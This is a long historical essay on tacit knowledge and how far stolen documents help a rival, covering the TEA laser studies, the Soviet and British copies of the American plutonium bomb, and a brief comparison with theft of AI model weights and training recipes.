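# Tacit knowledge and the limits of document theft in nuclear weapons and AI

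## What tacit knowledge is and why it might limit the theft of designs

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot. They learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge is set down in words, symbols, drawings or files, which others can copy without meeting the author. The distinction comes from the philosophy and sociology of science, but it also matters for security. If a spy copies a drawing whose makers also relied on skills it does not record, the spy's government still has to develop those skills, and the theft saves it less time than it might have hoped.

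Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons. Several states obtained a design or a detailed description of another country's bomb and still took years to build one. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing such weapons, which would partly explain the delay. The argument could also apply to AI, because companies that develop it now hold written methods and finished models that others might want to steal. How well it applies to either depends on what "tacit knowledge" covers, and writers have used the term for several different things.

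### Knowing and telling

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was riding a bicycle. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a rider may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still go on cycling.

People can teach skills, but Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by intelligent effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Polanyi thought the same was true of much professional knowledge. Medical students, for example, can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognize the disease only by practicing at the bedside. On this view, a document is much less useful to readers who cannot supply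 what it leaves out.

### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

Polanyi wrote mainly about individuals. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how a skill moves from one group to another, using a case small enough to follow laboratory by laboratory. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other physicists wanted one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether the laser worked.

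*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports on seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed members of each, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, which included preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved someone going to work at another laboratory for a time. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

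Even a visit often left questions unanswered, because the hosts did not know which features of their own laser were important. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that believed this found the machining impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

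Sometimes the missing detail was how to interpret a word. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins recalled working with a physicist, Bob Harrison, who knew that certain electrical leads in the laser had to be "short". Harrison made them short by his own standards, and the laser would not run. He eventually had to mount the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame so that their terminals sat close to the electrode. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained that a builder who had visited another laboratory would have put up such a frame from the start, whereas one with only a circuit diagram would naturally leave the heavy part on the bench. Physicists later worked out why the length mattered and could state a limit of eight inches, so a written instruction could then tell a reader what "short" meant.

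The study has limits as evidence about theft. It covers a handful of laboratories and one device, and Collins did not say that building the laser from papers was impossible. A laboratory might also reinvent it without reading anything. One British and one French group were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

Some scientists also withheld knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failure of the journal articles is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was tacit than it seems, because the scientists could easily have written down some of what was missing. The failure of preprints and internal reports is stronger evidence,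 though Collins did not describe how complete those were.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and knowledge that people withhold

Collins came to think that his early work had conflated different kinds of tacit knowledge. In his 2010 book, he sorts it into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell but do not, because of how they deal with one another. An expert may assume that a newcomer already knows an essential detail, or neither may realize that one of the expert's habits matters, as with the leads of the laser. Writing everything down may also cost too much. A firm could replace an old warehouseman who can find any part on request with a numbered catalog, but it may reasonably prefer to keep him. Any one piece of such knowledge can become explicit, but Collins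 argued that all of it will never be explicit at once, because there will always be details whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, and here Collins returned to the bicycle. Polanyi himself had written down a rule for balancing. A rider who tilts must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, and the radius *r* of the curve should follow

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

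where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. A larger tilt therefore calls for a tighter curve, and a higher speed for a wider one. The rule is explicit, and an engineer could build a machine that balances by it. People cannot use it because they react too slowly. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, Collins suggested, the bicycle would fall so gradually that a rider could consult a booklet and correct the steering in time.

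Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community's life. Collins pointed out in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That standard comes from the people who bake and eat bread, and it changes as they do. Collins saw no way, given what is now known, to make this kind of knowledge explicit. He also stressed that most real skills mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge, which feel much the same to a learner.

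Knowledge that people withhold, either to protect a secret or because a journal allows too few pages, needs its own name here. Collins's 2010 scheme puts it under the relational heading, and he has since said that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational. His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), listed "concealed knowledge" apart from four other types and remarked that it held little philosophical interest. It matters a great deal to a thief, however, because a laboratory's internal files may well contain everything that its published papers left out. The word "tacit" is better kept for what even a complete set of files would lack, such as a detail that nobody in the laboratory had noticed, a skill in a machinist's hands, or a standard that the staff share without discussing it.

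In practice, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether knowledge was concealed or just left unmentioned. The title of Collins's paper refers to a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Western laboratories failed to match it for about twenty years. Physicists in Glasgow managed it in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Moscow colleague. Among other things, they learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread. A published diagram had shown a short thread, but readers could easily take the diagram for a schematic. Collins was unsure whether the thread's length had gone unexplained because of concealment, a mismatch in what the two sides thought worth mentioning, or both.

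### The argument about nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons program has two tasks. The first is to obtain fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. This takes heavy industry. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. The second is to design and build a device that brings the fissile material together fast enough to explode. A stolen bomb design helps mainly with this second task.

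MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is also mostly about the second task. They set it out in full in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a book by MacKenzie. It starts from the common claim in nuclear policy that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They reasoned that this would be true if all the knowledge involved were explicit, because textbooks and official histories exist in so many copies that only a social catastrophe could destroy them. Skills are easier to lose, because they decay without practice and die with the people who have them if no younger generation learns them. A lost skill has to be developed again, since no sufficient instructions exist, and there is no reason in principle to expect this to be easier the second time.

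If explicit knowledge is enough to build a nuclear weapon, a state that starts later with fissile material, public physics and a detailed diagram should find the rest straightforward. If specific tacit knowledge matters, that state should struggle with many of the same problems as the original builders, and its bomb should tend to differ somewhat from the original even when the state tries to copy it exactly.

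MacKenzie and Spinardi offered three kinds of evidence. The first was the wartime history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The second was interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who described a kind of judgment that computer programs had not replaced. The third was the record of how the bomb spread to other countries.

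Physicists underestimated how much work it would take to build the bomb at Los Alamos. The five introductory lectures given to recruits when the laboratory opened in 1943 show that the basic idea of the bomb was already in place. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the plutonium existed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had guessed in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that fall, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

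Much of the growth came from work that the physicists had expected to be simple. They had thought of buying a gun from the military to fire one piece of fissile material into another, but found they had to design most of it themselves. In 1944 they learned that plutonium from reactors would not work in a gun. They turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives compress a core of fissile material. This took them into fields few of them knew. Their early theoretical work on implosion was too formal to be of much use, and the physical intuition they needed came largely from Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist. Other staff had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to work plutonium, which had first been made only a few years before, and how to make many detonators fire at almost the same instant.

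Not all of this is evidence of tacit knowledge. Part of the increase in staff came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos rather than beside the reactors. The trouble with reactor plutonium came from a missing fact that a later program could learn from a single sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that the physicists might have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but called this conclusion tentative. A larger difficulty for the question of theft is that Los Alamos had no earlier bomb to copy. Its history is good evidence that physics on paper was not enough to build one, but it cannot show how far a state would get with Los Alamos's finished drawings.

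The record of the bomb's spread comes closer to doing that. By the mid-1990s five states besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions, and MacKenzie and Spinardi counted three more that could do so or once could. Most of these programs had little contact with experienced designers, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. The two admitted that this looks bad for their case at first, but argued that the programs look like reinvention on closer examination. Each appears to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even the Soviet program, which had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. But nearly every state had to produce its fissile material as well as its weapon, and money and urgency varied a great deal. The number of years to a first test therefore does not measure how hard the weapon itself was to make, and MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to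 put a figure on that difficulty.

Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If design and production stopped for long enough (they suggested two generations), a state that wanted the bomb again would have to redo much of the original work, even with detailed records. They gave several reasons for caution about this conclusion. Unlike the first builders, later ones know that the task is possible. Some of the relevant skills survive in the nuclear power industry and in other military work with explosives. And a state or group content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the difficulty. In a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that they had found nothing to rule out someone building such a device reasonably quickly.

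The claim that matters for theft is more modest than uninvention and easier to test. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis judged that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a secret weapons program. It makes early failures more likely and the work slower and more expensive, which gives other governments time to respond. If that is right, the knowledge missing from stolen documents delays a program, and the useful question about any theft is by how long.

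### Black-boxing

The delay can shrink over time, because people build skills into equipment. Sociologists call this black-boxing. A machine or program does what once took a skilled person, so its users no longer need the skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and their staff only have to learn to use it. In bomb design, computers now do calculations that people once did by hand. At Los Alamos a group of women, many of them wives of the scientists, spent weeks working through the arithmetic of implosion on hand-operated calculators, with each woman doing one type of operation.

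MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that such purchases make a weapons program easier. But they doubted that purchases remove the need for skilled people, and pointed to Iraq, which bought a great deal of equipment before 1991 and still had no bomb. The two positions are compatible, because black-boxing replaces only the skill that went into the box, and people must still supply any other skills the task requires. How much a thief gains from a black box therefore depends on how much of the task it performs.

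### What a thief could take from an AI developer

An AI developer has two things worth stealing, the model's weights and its training recipe, and they differ in this respect. The weights are a very large set of numbers, stored as files, that are adjusted as the model learns from its training data and that determine what it can do. *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter from the American research organization RAND, describes them as representing everything a model has learned. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model and get answers from it, a process called inference. The training recipe consists of the methods, choices of data, settings and code used to produce the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, notes that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers,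 whereas its technical insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and can leak through a conversation.

A stolen training recipe resembles a stolen bomb design, at least on the surface. How much it would help a capable rival depends on how much unwritten know-how the rival would still need to train a comparable model, and how long that know-how would take to acquire. It is less clear that a rival who stole the weights would need such know-how, because training has already built the developers' skill into a file that a computer can copy exactly. The thief would still need hardware and people able to operate it. A thief who wanted to train a better model might also find that the weights do not show how to repeat the recipe that produced them.

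## The Soviet copy of the American plutonium bomb, 1945 to 1949

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state working from a stolen weapon design. Yuli Khariton, the physicist who led the design work, had a description and a detailed diagram of an American bomb that had worked, but nobody on his team had helped build the original. They tested their copy in August 1949, about four years after the documents arrived. To judge from those four years how hard the design was to copy, we need to know when the plutonium was ready.

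### Fuchs's documents and their readers

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British group at Los Alamos in 1944 and worked on the plutonium bomb. Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Fuchs approached the Soviet embassy in London of his own accord and refused the money that intelligence officers repeatedly offered him.

In June 1945, about a month before the first American test, Fuchs gave a package to a courier named Harry Gold in Santa Fe. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), it contained an attempt at a comprehensive description of the bomb, with a diagram. Fuchs reported again in September, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, on how fast the Americans were producing uranium and plutonium and on ideas for better bombs. In October a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb reached Lavrenti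 Beria, the security chief whom Stalin had put in charge of the Soviet project.

Fuchs also passed on the finding that plutonium from reactors would not work in a gun-type bomb, which had upset the work at Los Alamos in 1944. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, said that this was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Once they knew this, they could plan for implosion from the start.

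All of this material went to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, who was allowed to share parts of it with Khariton and a handful of others. The rest of the staff received general instructions and had to justify their own choice of each component. Holloway said that many of them believed another group had already worked on the same problems, and that Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. The staff learned only around the end of the Soviet Union that they had been following an American design.

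This secrecy complicates any argument about tacit knowledge, because a physicist who could not see the American result had to work it out again, however clearly Fuchs had written it down.

### The decision to copy

Khariton's group was already working on its own bomb when the documents arrived. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. In an article that Shamberg quotes, Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov wrote that relations with the United States were so tense that any other choice for the first test would have been "intolerable and simply flippant". Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides wanted the American design because they did not fully trust Soviet scientists to produce an original one.

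The scientists also had personal reasons for caution. Project veterans told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of honors for them if the test succeeded and punishments if it failed, with execution for the leaders. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. Copying a design that had already worked was the safest choice for them, whether or not they could have finished their own.

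### Building the copy

The government founded Khariton's laboratory, KB-11, in April 1946 at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. A decree that June required it to produce experimental models of the bomb by September 1947. The laboratories began work only in the spring of 1947 and missed the deadline. In February 1948 the government conceded that the major components were still unfinished, citing the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. It set a new deadline of March 1, 1949, which KB-11 also missed. According to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book, many Western soldiers and politicians had been sure in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb. The test therefore came startlingly early for Washington, even though it was about two years behind the project's own schedule.

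Khariton, like the founders of Los Alamos, had underestimated the staff he would need. He first listed 70 people, and someone asked him why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the weapons center that grew out of KB-11, puts KB-11's total staff in 1947 at 1,285, of whom only 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technical workers. Khariton's list presumably included only specialists, whereas the total covers everyone who worked for the laboratory, so comparing the two figures exaggerates his mistake.

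Most of the serious problems were in engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a judgment that the scientists were "too inexperienced and amateurish in the complex processes of mass production". Even with the stolen material, Soviet chemical engineers had to work out how to make large explosive castings of consistent quality, then test at length whether the charges detonated uniformly. In 1948 the project brought in General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, as Khariton's deputy for engineering. Another senior engineer, V. I. Alferov, took over the electrical system that had to set off all the charges at the same instant.

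Of these two difficulties, the casting of explosives is better evidence for tacit knowledge, because the team knew what it wanted to make and still had to learn how to make it. The electrical trouble is weaker evidence. According to Shamberg, Soviet designers had intelligence on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. If so, at least part of the trouble came from a gap in the stolen files, which another document might have filled.

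By January 1949 the team had solved the design problems and spent the months until August on tests. On August 29 it exploded the bomb on a tower in Kazakhstan. Beria immediately called a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this explosion looked the same.

The people involved described the Soviet bomb as very close to the American original, with minor differences. These differences fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but Holloway offered a simpler explanation, that an exact copy would have cost more to make.

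### Khariton's account of what the documents saved

Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He was better placed to judge than almost anyone else, because he had run the work and read the documents.

Khariton also had a reason to play down the documents, because he and his colleagues deserved more credit if the documents had saved them less work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers, including Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed that the bomb was mainly the work of spies. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov set out to refute this claim. A related article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Soviet scientists speak out*, reports that the two men wholly rejected the idea that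 Soviet scientists deserved little credit for the first bomb.

Still, he acknowledged the theft. In 1992 he told the newspaper of the Russian armed forces that the first bomb was a replica of the American one, and two years later he and Smirnov wrote that Soviet intelligence had "played an outstanding role". These admissions make him a more credible witness, because they did not help his reputation as the bomb's chief designer. Other evidence also supports his description of the work. Chernyshev reports that KB-11 detonated more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the bomb, in dozens of large experiments and hundreds of smaller ones.

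It is less clear why the team had to repeat so much, but some of the repetition came from suspicion and secrecy, and would have been necessary even if Fuchs's papers had contained everything the Americans knew. Kurchatov feared that the Americans might have planted the material to mislead Soviet science. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that just establishing its authenticity took a large amount of research and calculation. Most of the staff also could not know that an answer already existed.

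Khariton was also speaking of the volume of experimental work, not the time it took. People who know roughly what result to expect can plan an experiment better and waste less time on alternatives. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves noted that the Soviet team pursued fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The team's confidence in doing so came partly from Fuchs and partly from the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project. The report was public, and a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of it in 1946.

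### When the plutonium was ready

Holloway said that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get the uranium for its reactors. Chernyshev puts Soviet production at 2 tons of ore in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, far too little to run a reactor. He argues that an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced the bomb sooner, because the uranium was not available.

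In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Khariton later passed on Kurchatov's opinion of how much time this had saved on the first, experimental reactor. Holloway gives the figure as a year, and Chernyshev gives it as several years. Both versions go back to the same conversation, so the larger figure has no independent support.

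The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The plutonium for the bomb had to come from a much larger complex in the Urals, whose construction employed 45,000 people, as many as Hanford had at its peak. Its production reactor began operating on June 19, 1948. The separation plant, which extracted plutonium from the irradiated uranium, opened that December. A third plant received its first material in February 1949 and made the metal parts for the bomb in August, the month of the test.

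Holloway recalled that problems had closed the first reactor for a year. This is hard to reconcile with Chernyshev's dates, which leave only fourteen months between the start of the production reactor and the test. The reactor may well have shut down, but it must have been for less than a year.

| Year | Bomb design, from Shamberg | Plutonium, from Chernyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Khariton receives Fuchs's material | Decree to build the plant in the Urals, December |
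| 1946 | Government founds KB-11, April | Experimental reactor starts, December |
| 1947 | Laboratories begin work, spring | Plant under construction |
| 1948 | Government sets new deadlines, February | Production reactor starts, June; separation plant opens, December |
| 1949 | Team solves the design problems, January | Metal parts ready, August |

The plutonium was the last thing to be ready. Dennis similarly describes the four years as the time it took to produce an entire nuclear industry. Plutonium remained scarce even after the test. By Chernyshev's figures, the Soviet stock at the end of 1949 was about a fiftieth of what American reactors had produced by then.

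### What a stolen design can save

Project planners call the longest chain of necessary tasks the critical path, because it determines the finishing date. Suppose a state needs four years to produce plutonium and three to design a bomb, and works on both at once. It will have a bomb after four years. Stealing a design that saves two years of design work would not bring the bomb any sooner, because the plutonium would still take four years.

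If *M* is the time needed for the material and *D* the time needed for the design, the time to a bomb is

*T* = max(*M*, *D*)

and a theft that takes *s* years off the design work brings the bomb forward by

max(*M*, *D*) − max(*M*, *D* − *s*)

In the example this is 4 − 4, or zero. If the material had taken only two years, the same theft would have cut the total from three years to two, a gain of one year for the state, although it saved the designers two years.

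The formula also shows why the four Soviet years are weak evidence of how hard the bomb was to copy. If *M* is four years, the test comes after four years whether the copy takes six months or three and a half years, so the total only sets an upper limit on the difficulty.

The team had solved its design problems by January 1949, about seven months before the plutonium parts were ready. It used those months for testing, some of which may have been indispensable, so the design had between zero and seven months to spare. If Fuchs's documents saved the designers two years, then without them the design would have been finished after the plutonium parts, and the bomb test would have come between seventeen months and two years after August 1949. If the documents saved less than seven months, doing without them might not have delayed the test at all.

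This calculation treats the two tasks as separate, but the designers needed plutonium samples for their measurements, so a late reactor could also delay the design.

Espionage also affected the production of material. Chernyshev writes that Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after receiving information that the first American reactor had worked. The choice was risky, because the Soviet Union had no reactor and the Americans were also pursuing enriched uranium. It proved to be a good choice because the Soviet enrichment plants ran into severe trouble and, by Holloway's account, produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the Soviets had relied on uranium, they would probably have had to wait until then for their first bomb. The news about the American reactor contained no design, but if it helped the Soviets avoid this delay, it may have saved them as much time as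 the bomb design did.

### Estimates of the time saved

Published estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union mostly fall between one and two years. Shamberg cites several publications for the figure of one year. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies combined. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing Holloway's research, reports his view that espionage saved months or even years. In his later interview, Holloway gave no figure but said the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead more slowly without the intelligence.

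All of these estimates are judgments about a hypothetical program with the same people and no spies. They are at least compatible with the dates. If design work would have delayed the test in a program without spies, then bringing the test forward by one year required saving between twelve and nineteen months of that work. That is a substantial part of the job, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fuchs's papers were of little use. The estimates fit better with Khariton's words if the documents mainly spared the team false starts and alternatives, and left it to do most of the experiments on the design it had chosen.

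Kurchatov described this kind of help as early as 1943, when the intelligence came mostly from Britain. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official, that the intelligence had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and made it possible to bypass some of the work.

### Knowing that a bomb was possible

The intelligence also showed that a bomb could be built, but for years this had little effect on Soviet policy. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected that the report was a trap. Kurchatov read it about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Yet in May 1945, after receiving much more intelligence, he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for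 his laboratory.

The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 changed this. It showed Stalin, without any help from spies, that the bomb worked. Two weeks later he set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

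Fuchs's documents helped in a narrower way, by identifying a route, plutonium and implosion, that had led to a working weapon. This made it easier for the project's leaders to commit enormous resources before they had results of their own. Chernyshev notes that in many cases they began building full-scale plants before the experimental ones had produced reliable data. This would have been much riskier without a proven example to follow.

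### The design tested in 1951

The Soviet physicists kept working on their own design. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy the American bomb had forced the team to slow this work for a time, but the team began experiments on the design in the spring of 1948. In 1949 four of their colleagues reported calculations and experiments showing that it would outperform the American one. The team tested the bomb successfully in 1951. By Khariton and Smirnov's account, it weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

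If the Soviet Union would have had its first bomb in 1951 without Fuchs, his documents saved about two years, but this estimate is rough. Work on the copy took people away from the Soviet design, which they might otherwise have finished sooner. But they also learned to make explosives and firing systems for the copy, which must have helped them with the next bomb. The 1951 date may also reflect another wait for material. Shamberg describes the bomb as fueled by enriched uranium, which was not available earlier, although Chernyshev says a different device tested that year used that fuel.

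The 1951 test is stronger evidence of what the people who had read Fuchs's documents could do, because it showed that they could design a better bomb than the one they had copied. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had published calculations on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, before any intelligence arrived. Khariton and Smirnov maintained that the stolen documents "by themselves could produce nothing" without capable professionals and an industrial base. They again had an interest in saying so, but here their record supports them. A state with weaker physicists would probably have gained less from the same documents and might not have been able to tell whether they were genuine.

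## Britain and Livermore: bomb teams with inside access

Khariton's team had Fuchs's papers but nobody who had helped build the American bomb. The British team that began work in 1947 included scientists who had been at Los Alamos, and it could consult Fuchs in person until his arrest in 1950. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's files. If a lack of know-how slowed the Soviet copy, both teams should have found the work easier, but Britain needed more than five years to test a bomb, and Livermore's first three tests failed.

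### The British at Los Alamos

Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes Britain as the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941. A year later, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to enrich uranium. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled the British and American efforts, and British scientists moved to the United States.

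Fakley, in *The British Mission* (1983), counts 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, besides two consultants, Niels Bohr and Geoffrey Taylor. The laboratory placed the 19 in its existing groups, and six of them became heads of joint groups. Most worked on implosion and bomb assembly. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses, shaped charges that make the blast converge evenly on the core. But no British scientist joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

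The partnership ended soon after the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made passing on "restricted data" punishable by death. The British had already agreed to leave their written records at Los Alamos. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. A limited exchange of technical information resumed in 1948, but Fuchs's exposure as a Soviet spy in 1950 ended any prospect of a joint program.

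### A manual written from memory

William Penney, a leading figure in the mission, took charge of the bomb. On July 1, 1947, he completed a report that described the American weapon, divided the work of reproducing it into tasks and listed the open questions. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, the report was about as detailed as the description Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Tuck wrote much fuller notes around the same time. They became known as "Tuck's Bible", and the government has never published them.

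MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Los Alamos veterans helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because his spying for Moscow had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material away with him.

Like the Soviet team, the British decided to copy the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki, and for a similar reason. They wanted "the safe feeling" of making something that had already worked. They started with roughly the same written description as Khariton, but they also had colleagues who could explain it.

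### Where the experience ran out

The veterans could clearly list the bomb's components and explain the principle behind it, but they were much less sure how to make the components. Although they knew some tricks for handling plutonium, their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold the molten metal without reacting with it. The team also had to do a lot of work on polonium, a radioactive element used in the part of the bomb that starts the chain reaction.

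According to Fakley's account of the mission, the British had a gap in plutonium metallurgy because they had never worked in the groups that did it. The gap is therefore poor evidence for tacit knowledge. Metallurgists at Los Alamos knew which crucibles worked and could presumably have written much of this down. The same is true of the measurements that the British left behind and had to repeat. In both cases the British lacked explicit knowledge that American law prevented them from getting, and a spy with the right files could have supplied at least some of it.

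The explosive lenses are better evidence. Members of the mission had worked on implosion, and the British felt confident about this part of the bomb, but they found no way to stop the lenses from shrinking unevenly in their casts. They eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The firing circuits caused similar trouble. The team often had to invent methods for building them, and the women on the production staff then had to practice and perfect those methods.

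Soviet engineers, who had documents but no veterans, also struggled to cast explosives. Neither a description nor a colleague who had worked on the original seems to have been able to replace practice at this task. The British might still have done better with the Americans' full production records, which neither team had.

### From fewer than 400 people to more than 5,000

In November 1944 British scientists drew up the first plans for a postwar atomic research establishment. The plans allowed for fewer than 400 staff to work on reactors as well as weapons. Not counting industrial workers, the program employed more than 5,000 people by the start of 1952, more than 1,000 of whom worked only on weapons.

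These figures differ partly because the first covers a single research establishment and the second covers the whole program. Penney's estimates for the weapon are easier to compare. He first thought he would need about 220 people, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500, and that number had at least doubled by 1952. Penney underestimated the work even though, unlike Khariton and the founders of Los Alamos, he had seen a bomb built before.

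### Two changes of design

Britain set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb but tested a modified design. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then began to worry that a chain reaction might start by accident during this step. In September 1950 Penney reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's centre, and his staff used mechanical calculators to estimate how the new version would behave.

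They changed the design again in the middle of 1951. The third design compressed the core more strongly, but it was more complicated and less tolerant of an uneven implosion, a serious concern because the team could not cast its lenses accurately. Trials with explosives did not show until the summer of 1952 that the flaws were too small to make the bomb fail.

Penney made the first change to the American design to meet a safety requirement that the Americans had not imposed, and he might have made it even with a complete set of American drawings. The changes therefore do not quite show that the British could not duplicate the American bomb, although MacKenzie and Spinardi treat them as a sign of this and Dennis reads them in much the same way. The changes do account for some of the delay, since each required new calculations and trials. They also show that the team understood the bomb well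 enough to change its design and still succeed at the first attempt.

### Why it took Britain more than five years

Not all British officials gave the bomb priority. Other government organizations were slow to release skilled staff. When Penney's group separated from the department that had housed it, the two fought over 30 key people, of whom Penney kept 25. Even Winston Churchill, who returned as prime minister in 1951, was at first unsure that Britain needed its own bombs. Brown quotes him as arguing that Britain "should have the art rather than the article".

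Plutonium was also scarce. The two production reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, started in October 1950 and June 1951 and produced less than their designers had calculated. The first plutonium metal, cast in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb. In June, still without enough plutonium for the core, the team loaded the rest of the weapon onto a frigate bound for Australia. The core followed later by air. The team exploded the bomb aboard the frigate on October 3, 1952.

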